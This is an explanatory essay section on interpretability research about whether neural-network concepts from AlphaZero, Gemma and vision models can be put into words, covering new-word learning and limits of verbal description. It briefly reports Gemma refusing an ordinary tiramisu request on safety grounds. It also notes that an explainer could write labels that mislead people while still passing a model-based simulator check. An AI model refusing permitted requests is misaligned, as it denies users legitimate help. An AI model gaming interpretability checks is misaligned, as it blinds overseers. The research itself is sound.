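Poupart extended this approach with an SAE that separates features shared by a better and a worse continuation from features that differ between them. A simple classifier using all these features distinguished better from worse continuations with an F1 of only 0.58. He hand-picked the features he interpreted, and they represented familiar concepts, such as threats by a rook. It is evidently difficult to find a direction that matters for a plan and is also new to people.

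### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues, including Kim, avoided the need for a shared language in the AlphaZero study by teaching through examples. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should build one. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so an existing word suggests a match that may not exist. OpenAI once called a unit in a language model the "sentiment neuron" because its activation tracked whether a text was positive. A new name would remind researchers that the unit's concept probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

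They also argue that successful words are general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would rarely be useful, and "thing" conveys almost no information. Once a suitable word exists, people can combine it with others, as with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

Researchers have added new words to a language model's vocabulary. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the embedding of the new word until prompts containing it produce the intended kind of answer. In one experiment, Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word to stand for what Gemma considers good. Gemma's answers scored an average of 3.8 out of 5 when the researchers asked for one that was extremely good in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was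 extremely "not good", Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers, so the new word helped reveal one of Gemma's preferences, though the researchers could then describe that preference in ordinary English.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, compared new words with existing ones more directly. They trained new words for seven kinds of answer and then asked Gemma what each word meant. To check its replies, they replaced the new word in the prompt with a synonym or a longer description. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each version of the prompt closed.

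| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Single existing words did badly, but longer descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words on average. Descriptions fell furthest short for the frequent use of "like", which is easy to describe in English. Gemma failed to report what it had learned, so a poor description doesn't prove that a concept can't be described well in words.

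These seven concepts all already had simple English descriptions. A harder concept was answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than its usual answer. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. This concept is a better candidate for one that a model can learn more easily than people can describe.

Some of the synonyms worked for the model but not for people. When Gemma learned a word for one-sentence answers, it listed "lack" as a synonym. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request shortened Gemini's answers. An explainer could therefore write a label that misleads every human reader but still earns a high simulation score because another language model uses it correctly. Choosing a simulator from a different family might not expose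 the problem.

None of these words stands for a feature in a vision, chess or protein network. One could train a new word for such a feature in a vision-language model until the model correctly identifies which pictures show it, but people would still have to learn the word from examples. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that referring to a concept is different from understanding it.

### The case for existing language

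People often describe unfamiliar things by combining familiar words. One of MILAN's labels, "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", describes something English has no single word for, but it is easy to understand. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but object that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine.

That objection is weaker for labels written as code. A label written as a function, like the motifs for Stockfish, can be precise, and a programmer can give it a short name and use it inside other functions. Chess players similarly call a position a "fork" instead of explaining that one piece attacks two others.

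Despite their unusual moves, chess networks also use many familiar concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activations, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. Schut and colleagues linked their new concepts to known ones, such as space and recapturing a piece, and these links could be the start of a longer description of the new concepts.

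*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but deeper layers reach only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers may contain concepts that players have no words for, but they may also combine familiar concepts or drop information that no longer affects the choice of move.

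### Three limits of verbal description

"This feature cannot be put into words" can mean at least three different things.

When a concept has no word, it is slower to discuss, but a phrase or a new word solves the problem. Chess players, for example, could explain a fork in a sentence before anyone coined the term.

**The description is too long to use.** A feature may respond to 40 combinations of pieces, each easy to state. A program could list them all and predict the feature perfectly, but a reader couldn't keep them in mind. In the extreme case, the network's weights completely describe every feature, but nobody considers them a sufficient explanation.

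Some properties are too fine to describe in words. People can see that two faces or two wood grains differ without being able to say how. Sometimes numbers help, as with the angle of a stripe, but a texture might need thousands of them, while a picture shows it at once.

Actual cases can be hard to classify. The results for suppression in V1, for example, could be weak because so many different patterns silence a neuron that one paragraph can't list them, or because the patterns are too fine to describe.

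An experiment could help to separate the limits. Different groups of people would receive a short phrase, a long description or only examples of the same feature, and then predict its activation on new inputs, including contrastive ones. A program would also apply the long description. These are the results one would expect:

| Problem | Short phrase | Long description, read by people | Long description, run as code | Examples only |
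|---|---|---|---|---|
| No word exists | good | good | good | good |
| Description too long to use | poor | poor | good | poor or good |
| Property too fine for language | poor | poor | poor, unless it uses measurements | good |
| No pattern that people can recognise | poor | poor | poor or good | poor |

For AlphaZero's concepts, only the last column has data. If another group of grandmasters read the best available description and improved as much as those who studied the puzzles, that would suggest the concepts only lack a name. If they improved less, researchers could then write the description as a program and test it on the same positions. A program that found AlphaZero's moves would show that the concept can be stated, even if the statement is too long for a player to use during a game.
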